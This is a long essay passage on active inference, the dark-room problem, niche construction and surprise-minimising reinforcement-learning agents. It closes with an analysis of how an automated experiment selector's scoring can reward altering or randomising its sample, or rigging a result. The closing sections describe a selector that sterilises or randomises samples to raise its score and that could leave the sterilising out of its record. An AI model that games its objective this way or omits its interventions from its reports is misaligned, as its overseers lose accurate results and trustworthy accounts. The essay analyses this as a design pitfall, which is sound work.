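In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) tested what happens without the information-seeking term. They put a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave it a mild electric shock. The rat preferred to avoid shocks but knew almost nothing about which squares were safe. It had no preference for any particular place, and at each move it could take one step or stay put.

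The rat visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Friston and colleagues then replaced expected free energy with expected loss alone, which has no novelty term. With this change, the rat made one move, returned to its starting square and stayed there for the rest of the run. It was safe there and had no reason to leave, so it never learned where the shocks were.

The comparison isolates the novelty term well, but Friston and colleagues' simulation overestimates that term for unvisited squares. It calculates novelty with an approximation that is accurate when the agent has plenty of evidence, and the rat has almost none about a square it hasn't visited. For two possible outcomes, the approximation gives 0.72/*n* bits, where *n* is the weight of the rat's evidence about a square. This weight is 1/32 before the first visit and rises by one with each visit, so an unvisited square has a novelty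 of 23 bits. But the rat can only find out whether it gets a shock, and an observation with two possible results cannot carry more than 1 bit. By the rat's preferences, moving from a square it knows to be safe to one with even odds of a shock is about 1.4 bits worse than staying. With the exact information gain, it would therefore have stayed on the safe square.

The run ended at 64 moves, when the rat had covered nearly all of the maze. The formula suggests that if the run had continued, the rat would have kept patrolling the safe squares it had visited least, as long as it had no other reason to prefer one. A safe square's novelty falls to 0.70 bits after one visit and 0.36 after two but never reaches zero, and this rat always takes the action with the best score. If it preferred one safe square by only 0.1 bits, it would stop patrolling after about eight visits to each of the others and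 stay on that square for good, even if it was dark.

When Friston and colleagues gave the rat a preference for the centre of the maze, it explored far less and left much of the maze unvisited. They put it back at the entrance five times and let it make eight moves each time. After four runs, it had learned enough to take the shortest path.

They also ran a version of the T-shaped maze in which visiting the cue was slightly unpleasant. The cue was 95% reliable, so it offered 0.71 bits of information, while the unpleasantness lowered the score by one natural unit, or 1.44 bits. A rat that planned only one move ahead never left the starting point, even though its score included the epistemic term. A rat that planned two moves ahead, and took account of what it would believe after seeing the cue, went to the cue because it could foresee that the information would lead it to food. In this maze,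 then, the rat moved because it could plan, as the bonus for information was too small on its own.

### The origin of the term

The simulation shows what the novelty term does once a programmer has included it. Seth and colleagues make the stronger claim that epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" and are not added to it separately. Their letter cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* for the different forms of expected free energy, but that paper, by three of the same four researchers, argues the opposite.

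The reply depends on this point, because other extensions of free energy into the future produce different behaviour. Under the Free Energy of the Future, which lacks the reward for information, staying scores 1.32 bits for the agent by the beach and looking scores 1.74, so it stays. Under the Free Energy of the Expected Future, in the case where only risk remains, looking scores 0.74 bits and the agent looks out, but it would look just as readily at a flag that somebody changed at random.

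Seth and colleagues do say that experiments could distinguish between such formulas. The random flag would be one such experiment, since an agent that minimises expected free energy would ignore it. If animals behaved like that agent, this would be good evidence that they value information, but it wouldn't show that the free energy principle requires them to.

### Agents without accurate models

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) attribute the paradox mainly to cognitivism, the traditional view that thinking consists of working with internal representations of the world. They object in particular to the assumption that an agent should have an accurate model of its surroundings. If accuracy is the aim, a dark room is ideal, because a very simple model can predict everything that happens in it.

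Their alternative is easier to see in an earlier simulation of phototaxis, or movement guided by light. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017) describes an agent that behaves adaptively using a simple model that hardly resembles its environment. Similarly, if we describe a thermostat as "predicting" 20 °C, its prediction is wrong in a cold house, and the error turns on the heating. Such an agent has no reason to seek a dark room where its predictions could become accurate, because it uses them to control its actions.

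This removes the puzzle for simple creatures without assuming that a bacterium has a detailed picture of the world. But a thermostat's 20 °C is a fixed expectation, so the proposal is close to the first reply and shares its main difficulty of explaining where the set points come from. It also explains little about curiosity. Buckley co-wrote the 2020 letter, but the agent in that letter needs a fairly good model to forecast what it would see outside and how its beliefs would change.

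### Surprise for its own sake

Clark divides the dark-room worry into three traps. In the "death trap", the agent starves in its dark corner. In the "boredom trap", it survives but seeks out only what it already expects. In the third, which he considers the most serious, the agent explores only as much as long-term prediction requires, while people seem to value novelty well beyond any use they have for it.

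One response is to give the agent a different goal. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) proposed a theory of exploration based on the information an animal is missing. In a 2013 commentary, which Clark discusses, Little and Sommer suggested that agents maximise the mutual information between their sensory input and their internal model of its causes. A dark room scores zero because its input never varies, and pure noise scores zero because the model can't account for it. The agent would therefore look for surroundings that vary in a complex but predictable way.

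Clark finds some support for this in experiments by Kidd and others with infants of seven and eight months. The infants were most likely to look away when events were either very predictable or very unpredictable. But expected information gain could explain the same pattern, since infants would learn little from either a certain outcome or noise. The experiments are evidence for some preference of this kind, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

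Clark rejects the change of goal because he thinks any goal defined purely in terms of information will fail in some environment. An agent that maximises mutual information could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into larger and larger patterns and learning to predict each one. An agent that wants its predictions to keep improving could sit in a dark room with a screen that supplies an endless series of puzzles, none of them too hard.

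Expected free energy has the same weakness. Suppose the agent by the beach has a screen that correctly answers a new yes-or-no question at every step by showing red or green. Watching the screen scores 0.74 bits each time, compared with 1.32 for sitting in the dark and 1.21 for a first look at the flag. The epistemic term doesn't depend on whether the answers matter, and the agent never runs out of things to learn, so it never leaves, even if every question is trivial.

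Sun and Firestone raise a different problem when they argue that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry without gaining anything useful, even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these activities in detail, but they don't consider this a failure, because they value the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses. They concede too much in one respect, since their formula rewards information whether or not it is useful, and so can explain why someone tries a rollercoaster once or opens an unfamiliar book of poems. It has much more trouble explaining why people ride the same track a tenth time or reread a poem they know by heart, when there is little left to learn.

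Clark answers that human beings usually avoid getting stuck because other people keep changing their surroundings. Mathematics, music, games and fashion continually supply new things to predict and new projects to pursue. A pianist's brain may only reduce prediction error, but it does so within a musical tradition that keeps producing harder pieces. Clark accepts that, on this view, most of the explanation of the modern mind has to come from social and intellectual history.

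This seems a more plausible account of poetry than any formula for information gain, though it makes the principle of minimising prediction error much less useful for predicting what people will do. Culture also creates traps, and Clark says that addiction and obsessive behaviour come close to the case of the agent with its puzzles. He compares the cultural process to an animal that repeatedly alters the niche in which it must make predictions.

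## Niche construction: changing the world to fit the model

Clark takes his comparison from evolutionary biology, where niche construction means that organisms change their own and others' surroundings. Earthworms, for example, change the structure and chemistry of the soil they burrow through. Their descendants therefore face different selection pressures from worms that colonise untouched ground.

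Biologists disagree about how important niche construction is in evolution. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) summarises the dispute before taking a side. Advocates rank niche construction alongside natural selection, because organisms pass on a modified environment that affects which traits succeed. Critics accept that these effects exist but treat them like any other environmental change, such as one caused by a volcano. They point out that the changes organisms make can lower reproductive success as well as raise it. Richard Dawkins accepts that a beaver's dam is an adaptation, since a good dam helps to preserve the genes behind dam building, but he regards its effects on other species as by-products.

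Constant and colleagues side with the advocates. They propose that niche construction lowers the free energy of the organism and its environment taken together. Organisms act on their expectations, and natural selection has favoured expectations that suit the organism, so the changes they make to their environment should on average make it fit them better. This would provide the systematic tendency that the critics say is missing. But acting on expectations improves an animal's chances only while those expectations suit its conditions. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has so far produced only predictions and has considered only the feedbacks that help a species adapt.

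### Environments that "learn" their inhabitants

The idea of a joint free energy depends on a symmetry in the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. These roles are reversed for the environment, because the organism's actions are the environment's inputs. The equations are the same whichever side one calls the inside. Constant and colleagues conclude that the environment also changes as if it were minimising a free energy and inferring the organism as a hidden cause. They add the two free energies to measure how well an organism and its niche suit each other.

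They also sketch a proof that both free energies are at their lowest when the two sides are synchronised. They illustrate this with a simulation of two songbirds that have the same generative model but different initial expectations. Each bird sings for two seconds and then listens. When the birds cannot hear each other, their songs drift apart, because the model is chaotic and small differences grow. When they can hear each other, their expectations synchronise. In a second simulation, one bird has more precise beliefs about a parameter that shapes the song, so the other bird does most of the adapting.

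This is a favourable case for the theory, because each bird's environment is another bird with the same model. Soil has no model of a worm in this sense. A more typical case is the desire path, a trail formed when people cut across a lawn instead of following the pavement. The trail attracts more walkers, who wear it down further. The wear records where people have walked, and it can be described as an estimate of where they will walk next.

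Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019) warn in *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* that the words "active" and "sensory" may mislead here. They use these words only to describe statistical dependence, so the terms can apply to things that do not literally act or sense. "Learning" is therefore a way of modelling the trail and implies no mental process in the grass. This approach lets a modeller describe the walker and the lawn with the same kind of equation and compare how fast each changes.

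*Extended active inference* applies the same symmetry to cognition. On this account, organisms "teach" the environment which actions to expect, and the environment comes to encode probabilistic "beliefs" about those actions. Part of the model that people usually place in the brain would then lie outside it.

### A simulated desire path

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a simulation in which an agent and its environment adapt to each other. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of an eight-by-eight grid and prefers to reach the top left corner without stepping on closed squares, although it can step on them. It always knows where it is, but it can only tell whether a square is open or closed by standing on it. At each move it can stay put or go up, down, left or right. It plans one move ahead and makes 16 moves in each trial.

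The agent's generative model has 64 hidden states, one for each position. It correctly represents how each action changes the agent's position, but has to learn how likely each square is to be open. After every move, the program updates the agent's preferences to favour squares that the agent can reach and from which the target is easy to reach. Expected free energy also gives the agent a reason to explore squares it is unsure about.

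Like the agent locked in the dark room, this agent learns by keeping a tally, with one weight for "open" and one for "closed" on each square. The environment has its own weights, which determine the actual probability that a square appears open. Whenever the agent visits a square, the program adds 1 to the environment's weight for "open", whatever the agent observed. A closed square therefore becomes more likely to appear open each time the agent walks over it, although the agent doesn't know this.

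The starting weights determine how quickly each side changes. An agent that starts with a weight of 1/8 on each outcome is 90% sure that a square is closed after seeing it closed once. With starting weights of 2, it is only 60% sure. Similarly, if a closed square starts with a weight of 1 on "closed" and nothing on "open", three visits give it a 75% chance of appearing open. If the starting weight on "closed" is 16, three visits give it only a 16% chance. (These percentages are simple arithmetic on the counting rule. The paper's text and captions disagree about some of the starting weights, but the comparison is always between fast and slow learners in malleable and rigid environments.)

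The table summarises what the agents had done by the fourth trial.

| Agent | Malleable environment | Rigid environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Followed the existing open route; had also opened up a shorter one, but never went back to it | Followed the existing open route |
| Slow learner | Wore a direct path to the target | Had not found an open route |

The fast learner first went straight towards the target across closed squares. It then remembered and avoided those squares, and had found the shortest open route by the third trial. In the malleable environment, its first crossing had made some of the closed squares more likely to be open, but it was already too sure they were closed to check. The slow learner took longer to conclude that squares were closed, so it kept crossing them until they opened, which created a shortcut. In the rigid environment, where the squares hardly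 changed, the slow learner went on to try a parallel route and eventually stopped on an open square short of the target, convinced that every square in between was closed.

To compare the agent with its environment, the researchers reduced the agent's estimates and the true state of the grid to two dimensions, which captured 98% of the variation. In their plots, the agent and environment move towards the same point. But the plots show how far each is from its own final state, so the lines would meet even if the agent's estimates stayed completely wrong.

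Free energy is a better measure of fit. The researchers averaged it over the 16 moves in each of 32 trials. The fast learner in the rigid environment did best, because it quickly learned a layout that stayed the same. In the malleable environment, the fast learner's free energy rose sharply in the early trials, because its own movements kept changing the squares it was trying to predict, but later came back down. The slow learner's free energy fell gradually in the malleable environment as the agent wore its path, but in the rigid one the agent remained mildly surprised throughout.

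The paper concludes that the minimum of free energy is a set of states of the agent and environment together, and need not be the point where the agent has fully adapted to a fixed environment. This is because free energy in the simulation depends on the agent's model and its observations, and those observations depend on squares the agent has altered. The final layout depends on where the agent has walked, so there is no single best model for it to find in advance.

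The agent with the lowest free energy in the simulation could barely change anything, so the conclusion does not mean that changing the world is a better way to lower free energy than learning about it. An environment can also "learn" about an organism without becoming a better place for it. The simulated environment's rule happens to suit the agent, because walking on a square can only make it more open. If footsteps turned the grass to mud instead, the program would add 1 to "closed". The squares would record the agent's route just as well, but the agent would like its surroundings less and less.

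### One process or several

A philosophical objection to extended active inference is that it merges three causal processes:

- Selective niche construction changes the selection pressures on later generations, as earthworms do.
- Developmental niche construction changes the conditions in which young organisms grow up and learn.
- In organism-niche coordination, an individual and its surroundings continually adjust to each other.

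The objection allows that the account may explain coordination, but denies that it captures the causes involved in the other two.

Constant and colleagues treat development and evolution as the same process at different speeds. Learning updates the parameters of one model, natural selection selects between models, and the slowly changing environment preserves what individuals do. They give the example of young capuchin monkeys in Brazil, which learn to crack palm nuts with stones. The young monkeys imitate adults, but they also learn from the stones, pieces of shell and oily residue that adults leave at cracking sites. These traces, some of which last for years, attract the young monkeys' attention and keep them practising.

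Ramstead and colleagues respond to a related doubt about whether groups and ecosystems last long enough, or have clear enough boundaries, to have Markov blankets. They propose blankets nested inside larger blankets that change more slowly. This gives a common notation for cells, organisms and societies, but the notation alone does not show that the same causes operate at each level.

The objection seems right about selection. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of offspring. The grid simulation has a single agent with fixed preferences that neither reproduces nor dies, so it cannot show how a changed environment affects evolution. The simulation's relevance to development is less clear. If a second, inexperienced agent arrived on the worn grid, it could find the shortcut already open and learn it quickly, much as a young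 capuchin benefits from an established cracking site. Adding such an agent would directly test the defenders' claim. Constant and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which variation within trials would represent development and variation between trials would represent inheritance.

### Three ways to make a prediction come true

The claim that agents change their surroundings to fit their predictions can mean three things. An agent may move to a place that already suits it, as when someone who is hot walks into the shade. It may alter a place to suit a goal, for example by putting up an awning. Or it may alter a place to make it easier to predict, whether or not the place becomes more pleasant.

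These acts can affect surprise differently. Suppose an agent regularly walks through a gate that is open 25% of the time, but the agent's model gives "open" a probability of 0.75. The table uses invented examples and splits average surprise, in bits, into variability and mismatch, as for the dark and lit rooms.

| Chance that the gate is open | Probability in the model | Variability | Mismatch | Average surprise |
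|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can remove the mismatch by learning how often the gate is open or by changing the gate to match its model. Either way, it still averages 0.81 bits of surprise. Propping the gate open permanently reduces surprise further, even though the gate then no longer matches the model. An agent that minimises surprise under a fixed model therefore tries to make the outcome it considers most probable happen every time, rather than make the world match the model exactly.

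The last row shows why predictability and goals can conflict. A gate that is always locked causes no surprise once the agent has learned to expect it, but the agent can't get through. If the 0.75 is instead a fixed preference, the locked gate has a surprisal of 2 bits every time, and the agent has a reason to open it. The agent could also get the observations it prefers by walking to another gate that is usually open, without changing the first one.

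The desire path in the grid simulation suits the agent's goal, but it was a side effect of the agent trying to reach the target.

### Imposing order on a chaotic world

A simulation from 1993 shows how an agent can benefit from making its environment easier to predict. Hübler and Pines, in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, used an environment whose state *y* is a number between 0 and 1 that changes at each step according to the logistic map:

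y(next) = p × y × (1 − y)

If *p* is below 3, the environment settles at a single value. Slightly above 3, it alternates between two values, and above about 3.57 it is mostly chaotic. Hübler and Pines also added random noise and let *p* drift slowly. The agent fitted a model to recent observations and tried to predict several steps ahead.

Prediction is hard in the chaotic range because small errors grow exponentially. When *p* is 4, for example, they double at each step on average, so an error of 0.001 grows to cover most of the state's range in about ten steps. The agent can avoid this by choosing a sequence of states for the environment to follow and pushing the environment towards it. The push at each step is the difference between the next state in the chosen sequence and the next state the agent's model predicts.

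Suppose the agent wants to hold the environment at 0.5 when *p* is 4. Left alone, the environment would go from 0.5 to 1, so the agent applies a push of −0.5. If noise moves the state to 0.51, the environment would go to 0.9996 without the push, but the push brings it to 0.4996, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0004. Hübler and Pines found that this kind of control kept the prediction error within limits instead of letting it grow with the number of steps.

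A constant state would be the best choice if random errors were the only concern. But an agent that holds its environment at 0.5 sees almost nothing of how it behaves in other states, so it has to guess the rest of its model by drawing straight lines between the few points it knows, which can cause large systematic errors. Hübler and Pines found that a chaotic sequence can give better predictions, because it takes the environment through its whole range. The sequence also leaves the agent better prepared for a sudden change in the noise. The agent still controls the environment, since it knows which chaotic sequence it has imposed.

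When two agents share an environment and only one controls it, the other can usually predict it better too, as long as the imposed sequence isn't chaotic. If both try to control it, the environment tends to follow the agent with the more complicated sequence, and the other agent's predictions become much worse. That agent usually does better to give up control and follow. The most stable arrangement has a leader whose sequence is on the edge of chaos, complicated enough to deter a challenge but still regular enough for the follower to predict. The model includes no penalty for exerting control, so it can't be used to determine when the effort would be worthwhile.

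Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2023), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, consider a different burden, maintaining a memory. In their model, the environment favours either left or right and occasionally switches. The agent gets a noisy reading of the current bias and combines it with its previous estimate. If its memory is too short, noise misleads it, and if its memory is too long, it relies on outdated information. The best length increases more slowly than the time between switches. Balancing the main terms in their formula makes it roughly proportional to the square root of that time, so if the environment switches a quarter as often, the best memory is only about twice as long.

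Lee and colleagues then let some agents affect how often the environment switches. A "stabiliser" makes switches rarer, and its effect is stronger the more closely its estimate matches the environment. In one example, the environment would normally switch with a probability of 0.2 at each step. By their formula, a stabiliser with a perfect estimate lowers this to 0.01, which reduces the uncertainty about whether the environment will switch next from 0.72 to 0.08 bits. A "destabiliser" of the same strength raises the probability to 0.39. This could help an agent whose competitors also need to predict the environment.

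The stabiliser has no preference for left or right and acts only to make the environment more predictable by keeping it as it is. Lee and colleagues predict that such behaviour will evolve when brain tissue uses a lot of energy, the environment is variable, and an organism benefits from representing many different conditions. A stable environment then partly replaces memory. In their formula, however, an agent has the greatest effect when its estimate is already accurate, so it has to learn about the environment before it can stabilise it.

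### Learning agents that avoid surprise

The agents in these models follow rules that their designers wrote in advance. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups instead used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. They studied what agents would learn to do if their reward depended on surprise.

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards agents for being in familiar states. During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has visited so far, and its reward for the next state is the negative of that state's surprisal under the distribution. The agent can increase its reward by returning to familiar states or by reaching a new situation in which future states will be more alike.

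Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player completes rows. The agent learned to clear rows and eventually stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. By contrast, agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris, and humanoids rewarded for novelty found many different ways to fall.

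Rewarding novelty still helped with some tasks. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes, so it had to accept more surprise at first to have less later. The surprise-minimising agent explored enough to find the safe room only when it was given a bonus for visiting new places. The humanoid on a treadmill also needed a novelty bonus to learn to walk well.

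Berseth and colleagues point out, however, that an agent can get low surprise trivially in an environment that stays calm by itself, so they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. An agent rewarded for low surprise has a reason to impose order only if disorder will otherwise reach it. Even then, its behavior depends on what it can observe, because changes that its sensors miss don't surprise it.

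One of their experiments used the predictability reward to give the agent a goal. They kept the reward formula the same but started the agent's history with pictures of Tetris boards they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern. These states then counted as familiar, so the agent arranged the blocks to resemble them. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that adding the predictability reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the main reward in an energy-pricing simulation made energy use steadier.

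Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, returned to the dark room. Their agent could see only a small area around it. Its world had an empty room and a busy room with two moving particles, which the agent could stop by tagging them. They compared three objectives:

- An agent that minimised the surprise of its observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
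- An agent that sought information about the hidden state found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them.
- An agent that minimised the variety of states it believed the world to be in, taken over the whole episode, found the particles and stopped them.

A simplified version with a single particle shows why. The particle jumps at random between four positions at each step, and we compare the uncertainty, in bits, after the agent has settled into each behaviour.

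| Behaviour | Next observation | Particle's current position | Positions over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Watches the particle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops the particle and watches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about its observations does as well by hiding as by stopping the particle, and hiding avoids the surprise of going to look. For an agent that wants only to know where the particle is, watching is as good as stopping it. Its objective is equivalent to maximising information gain about the state, so epistemic value by itself gives an agent no reason to impose order. Stopping the particle is better than both hiding and watching only under the third objective.

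The third objective has this effect only if the agent's model includes the particles while they are out of sight. If the agent has never discovered them, its model would represent the empty room as perfectly orderly, and the agent could stay there. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to lead the agent to situations it couldn't yet predict, as measured by disagreement among several versions of the model, so that it could find the particles and then learn to control them.

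*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that can either minimise or maximise surprise. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best, selects the objective. Its feedback depends on how much the agent changes the level of surprise it experiences, because an agent that acts at random cannot control this. The agent should therefore learn to create order in a chaotic environment and look for variety in a quiet one. Because the feedback measures only the agent's influence over its surprise, the bandit can favour an objective that the agent achieves easily but that has no further use.

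## What an experiment selector gains by changing what it studies

Rhinehart and colleagues' agents watched the moving particles or stopped them, depending on what earned a reward. An experiment selector has a similar choice whenever it can alter the thing it studies. Suppose a laboratory sample is either contaminated or clean, with even odds. The selector can run a test that is right 80% of the time, or it can sterilise the sample, which always leaves it clean. A designer could describe either action as "reducing uncertainty", and small differences in the formula determine which one the selector chooses. (The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores are arithmetic on them.)

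### Three scores for one sample

One possible score is the uncertainty that remains about the sample's state once the selector has finished, where lower is better. It starts at 1 bit. The test leaves an average of 0.722 bits, because the selector ends up 80% sure of the answer. Sterilising leaves none, so the selector sterilises. Even a perfect test could only tie with sterilising. A steriliser that worked on only 60% of contaminated samples would still match the original test, because the sample would be clean with a probability of 0.8, which also leaves 0.722 bits.

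Rewarding accurate forecasts has the same effect. Suppose the selector states a probability that the sample is now clean, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Its expected loss then equals its remaining uncertainty. A selector that sterilises is right every time, while one that tests is right 80% of the time. Deliberately contaminating the sample would work just as well, because the selector would again be certain of the state and its reward doesn't depend on whether the sample is clean.

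The selector could instead score each action by how much information a reading gives about the sample's state at the time of the reading. Expected free energy defines epistemic value this way, since both the state and the observation lie in the future and depend on the policy. Under this score, sterilising is worth nothing because a reading can't add to what the selector already knows. The selector therefore chooses the test, which scores 0.278 bits.

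This looks like the right behaviour, but it depends on the selector starting out unsure. If it is already 99% sure that the sample is clean, the test yields only 0.012 bits. The selector can score higher by first randomising the sample, for example by having a machine contaminate or sterilise it on a hidden coin toss. That restores the even odds and raises the gain from the test to 0.278 bits. The selector started out 99% sure of the sample's state and ends up 80% sure, yet it scores more than 20 times higher than if it had just run the test.

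The selector can also randomise and test the sample repeatedly. Tests of one untouched sample can never bring more than 1 bit in total, because there is only 1 bit to learn, but ten rounds of randomising and testing bring 2.78 bits. Even a selector that starts at 50/50 would randomise the sample after its first test, because a second test of the same sample would bring only 0.182 bits, compared with 0.278 bits after randomising. Epistemic value therefore gives the selector a reason to create disorder, whereas it simply gave Rhinehart and colleagues' agent no reason to impose order. A strong enough preference for "clean" readings can prevent this. For a selector that is 99% sure the sample is clean, randomising lowers the chance of a "clean" reading from 79% to 50%, so it won't randomise if its preferences give "clean" a probability above about 65%.

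The third score is the information that a reading gives about the sample's state before the selector did anything to it. Only testing the untouched sample scores above zero, because if the selector sterilises or randomises the sample first, the reading no longer depends on whether the sample was originally contaminated. The table gives all three scores in bits.

| Initial belief that the sample is clean | Action | Uncertainty left about the state | Information about the later state | Information about the original state |
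|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Test | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 50% | Sterilise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | Test | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 99% | Sterilise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | Randomise, then test | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0 |

Bayesian experimental design normally uses the third score, because its prior over the unknown does not depend on the design. But a programmer can easily turn it into the first score by mistake, by taking the entropy of the original state before the experiment and subtracting the entropy of the later state. Sterilising then scores 1 bit, compared with 0.278 for the test.

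Defining the unknown as the sample's state at a specific time prevents this error. No later action can change whether the sample was contaminated at nine o'clock, but sterilising it can change whether it is contaminated now. The specified time must also stay fixed, because if the program resets it before every step, the selector can randomise the sample's state at one step, which gains nothing, and then gain 0.278 bits by testing at the next.

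Scoring the original state removes the reward for disturbing the sample but adds no penalty for doing so. A 90% reliable test that destroyed the sample would score 0.531 bits, so the selector would choose it over the 80% test that leaves the sample intact. Anyone who still needs the sample has to add its preservation as a preference or a rule.

### Preparing a sample in order to learn

Experimenters constantly alter what they study, and often they should. Suppose the unknown is whether a strain of bacteria survives heating, again with even odds. The selector can heat the sample and then run the 80% test. If the sample has only a 50% chance of containing the bacteria before heating, the expected information gain is 0.073 bits, because a "clean" reading may mean only that the bacteria were never there. Adding the bacteria first raises the gain to 0.278 bits, while sterilising the sample first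 reduces it to zero.

Deliberate contamination is now the best choice, and there is nothing suspicious about it, because adding bacteria to a dish does not change the strain's heat resistance. The selector adds them so that the reading will depend more strongly on that resistance.

The physicist John Realpe-Gómez has modelled this kind of preparation. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (Realpe-Gómez, 2020) describes an experiment as a loop with four stages. The scientist turns knobs to put the system into a chosen initial state, the system runs by itself, the scientist measures it, and the measurement changes her internal state. She then restores the initial state and starts again. *How can scientists establish an observer-independent science?* (Realpe, 2022) presents a later version of the model, which expresses what she learns as the probability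 of each final state, given that she intervened to produce the initial one. Ideally, she would repeat the experiment for every possible initial state.

In this loop, the scientist sets the experiment's starting conditions but not its result. The same is true of adding bacteria and then heating them. Sterilising a sample to settle whether it is contaminated, by contrast, itself determines the result.

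Both papers include a version based on active inference, in which the scientist has a generative model of the apparatus and of the effects of her own actions. Realpe prefers a version based on enactivism, the view that perception arises from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. In this version, the scientist and the apparatus are two physical systems that influence each other, and she learns by stabilizing their interaction rather than by extracting properties the apparatus already had. Altering a subject and learning about it are therefore less clearly distinct.

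However, the model doesn't explain why a scientist would prepare an experiment instead of rigging it. It leaves out the period when scientists invent and adjust their procedures, and it assumes that observers are dispassionate and truthful. Realpe aims to derive equations like those of quantum theory, so his scientist repeats an established procedure and never has to choose between experiments.

### A forecast that becomes a target

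So far the selector has had no preference between clean and contaminated samples. Now suppose it has a target distribution that gives "clean" a probability of 0.9, and it chooses the action with the lowest risk, the divergence of the predicted state from the target. If it believes that the sample has an even chance of being clean, leaving it alone has a risk of

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737 bits

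Sterilising guarantees a clean sample and has a risk of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, so the selector sterilises. Testing has the same risk as leaving the sample alone, because on average a test doesn't change the forecast. Even if the selector subtracted the test's information gain from its risk, the test would score 0.459 bits and the selector would still sterilise. With the same subtraction, a test that was always right would score −0.263 bits, and the selector would choose it.

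If the selector's belief is also 90%, leaving the sample alone has no risk. The same target now gives the selector no reason to act, because that reason comes from the gap between the target and the belief.

Evidence can create this gap. Suppose the selector's forecast and target are both 90% clean, and the 80% test then reads "contaminated". By Bayes' rule, its belief that the sample is clean falls to 69%. If the target also changes to 69%, leaving the sample alone still has no risk, while sterilising has a risk of 0.53 bits, so the selector does nothing. If the target stays at 90%, leaving the sample alone has the higher risk, at 0.237 bits, so the selector sterilises.

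| Belief that the sample is clean | Target | Risk of leaving it alone | Risk of sterilising | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.737 | 0.152 | Sterilise |
| 69% | 90% | 0.237 | 0.152 | Sterilise |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0.531 | Leave alone |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.152 | Leave alone |

With the target at 90%, the choice changes when the belief is about 74%. A forecast therefore becomes a reason to alter the world if the selector keeps it as a target after the evidence has changed. It is impossible to tell from the number alone whether it is a forecast or a target. A programmer who saves yesterday's forecast and compares today's with it may accidentally create a goal.

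The result for matching beliefs and targets depends on using risk. If the selector instead minimises its average surprisal under the target, it sterilises even when its 90% belief that the sample is clean matches the target, because sterilising gives an average surprisal of 0.152 bits and leaving the sample alone gives 0.469 bits. Minimising risk can, oddly, favour contaminating a sample that is very likely to be clean. If the selector is 99% sure that the sample is clean, it could lower its risk to zero by contaminating it with a probability of one in eleven, which would bring the probability that it is clean down to the 90% target.

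### The scientist who fixes the results

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz thought of perception as unconscious inference. Jakob Hohwy develops this idea by comparing the brain to a scientist who tests hypotheses against sensory data and acts to get better data. In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) reply that such a scientist would have very poor standards, because the brain is committed in advance to the theory "I am alive". It doesn't test competing theories fairly, and it interferes with the experiment until it gets the result it wants. They call it "a crooked and fraudulent scientist" and say that only this kind of scientist could survive.

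One of their examples is a person with a temperature of 39.8 °C. If her body came to expect this temperature, she wouldn't live long. She has to keep expecting about 37 °C and do something about the fever, such as going to the doctor. Similarly, someone under a shower that is too hot has to treat the heat as improbable, even though all the evidence points to it, and act accordingly. In both cases the evidence has changed but the target hasn't, as with the sample at 69%.

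Changing a belief can't lower surprisal itself, so Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that perception without action makes no sense for a living thing, and that an accurate picture of the world is worthless unless it helps the organism decide what to do.

Their examples show why an organism needs targets that resist evidence, but "fraudulent" is the wrong word for most of this behaviour. The person with a fever goes to the doctor because she believes the thermometer. She would be committing fraud if she reported a reading of 37 °C. Similarly, a selector that sterilises a sample and records that it did so deceives nobody, but it would mislead others if it left the sterilising out of the record. A test of the sterilised sample will show "clean" 80% of the time, whatever the sample was like before, and a colleague who sees that reading without knowing about the sterilising will be 80% confident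 that the original sample was clean.

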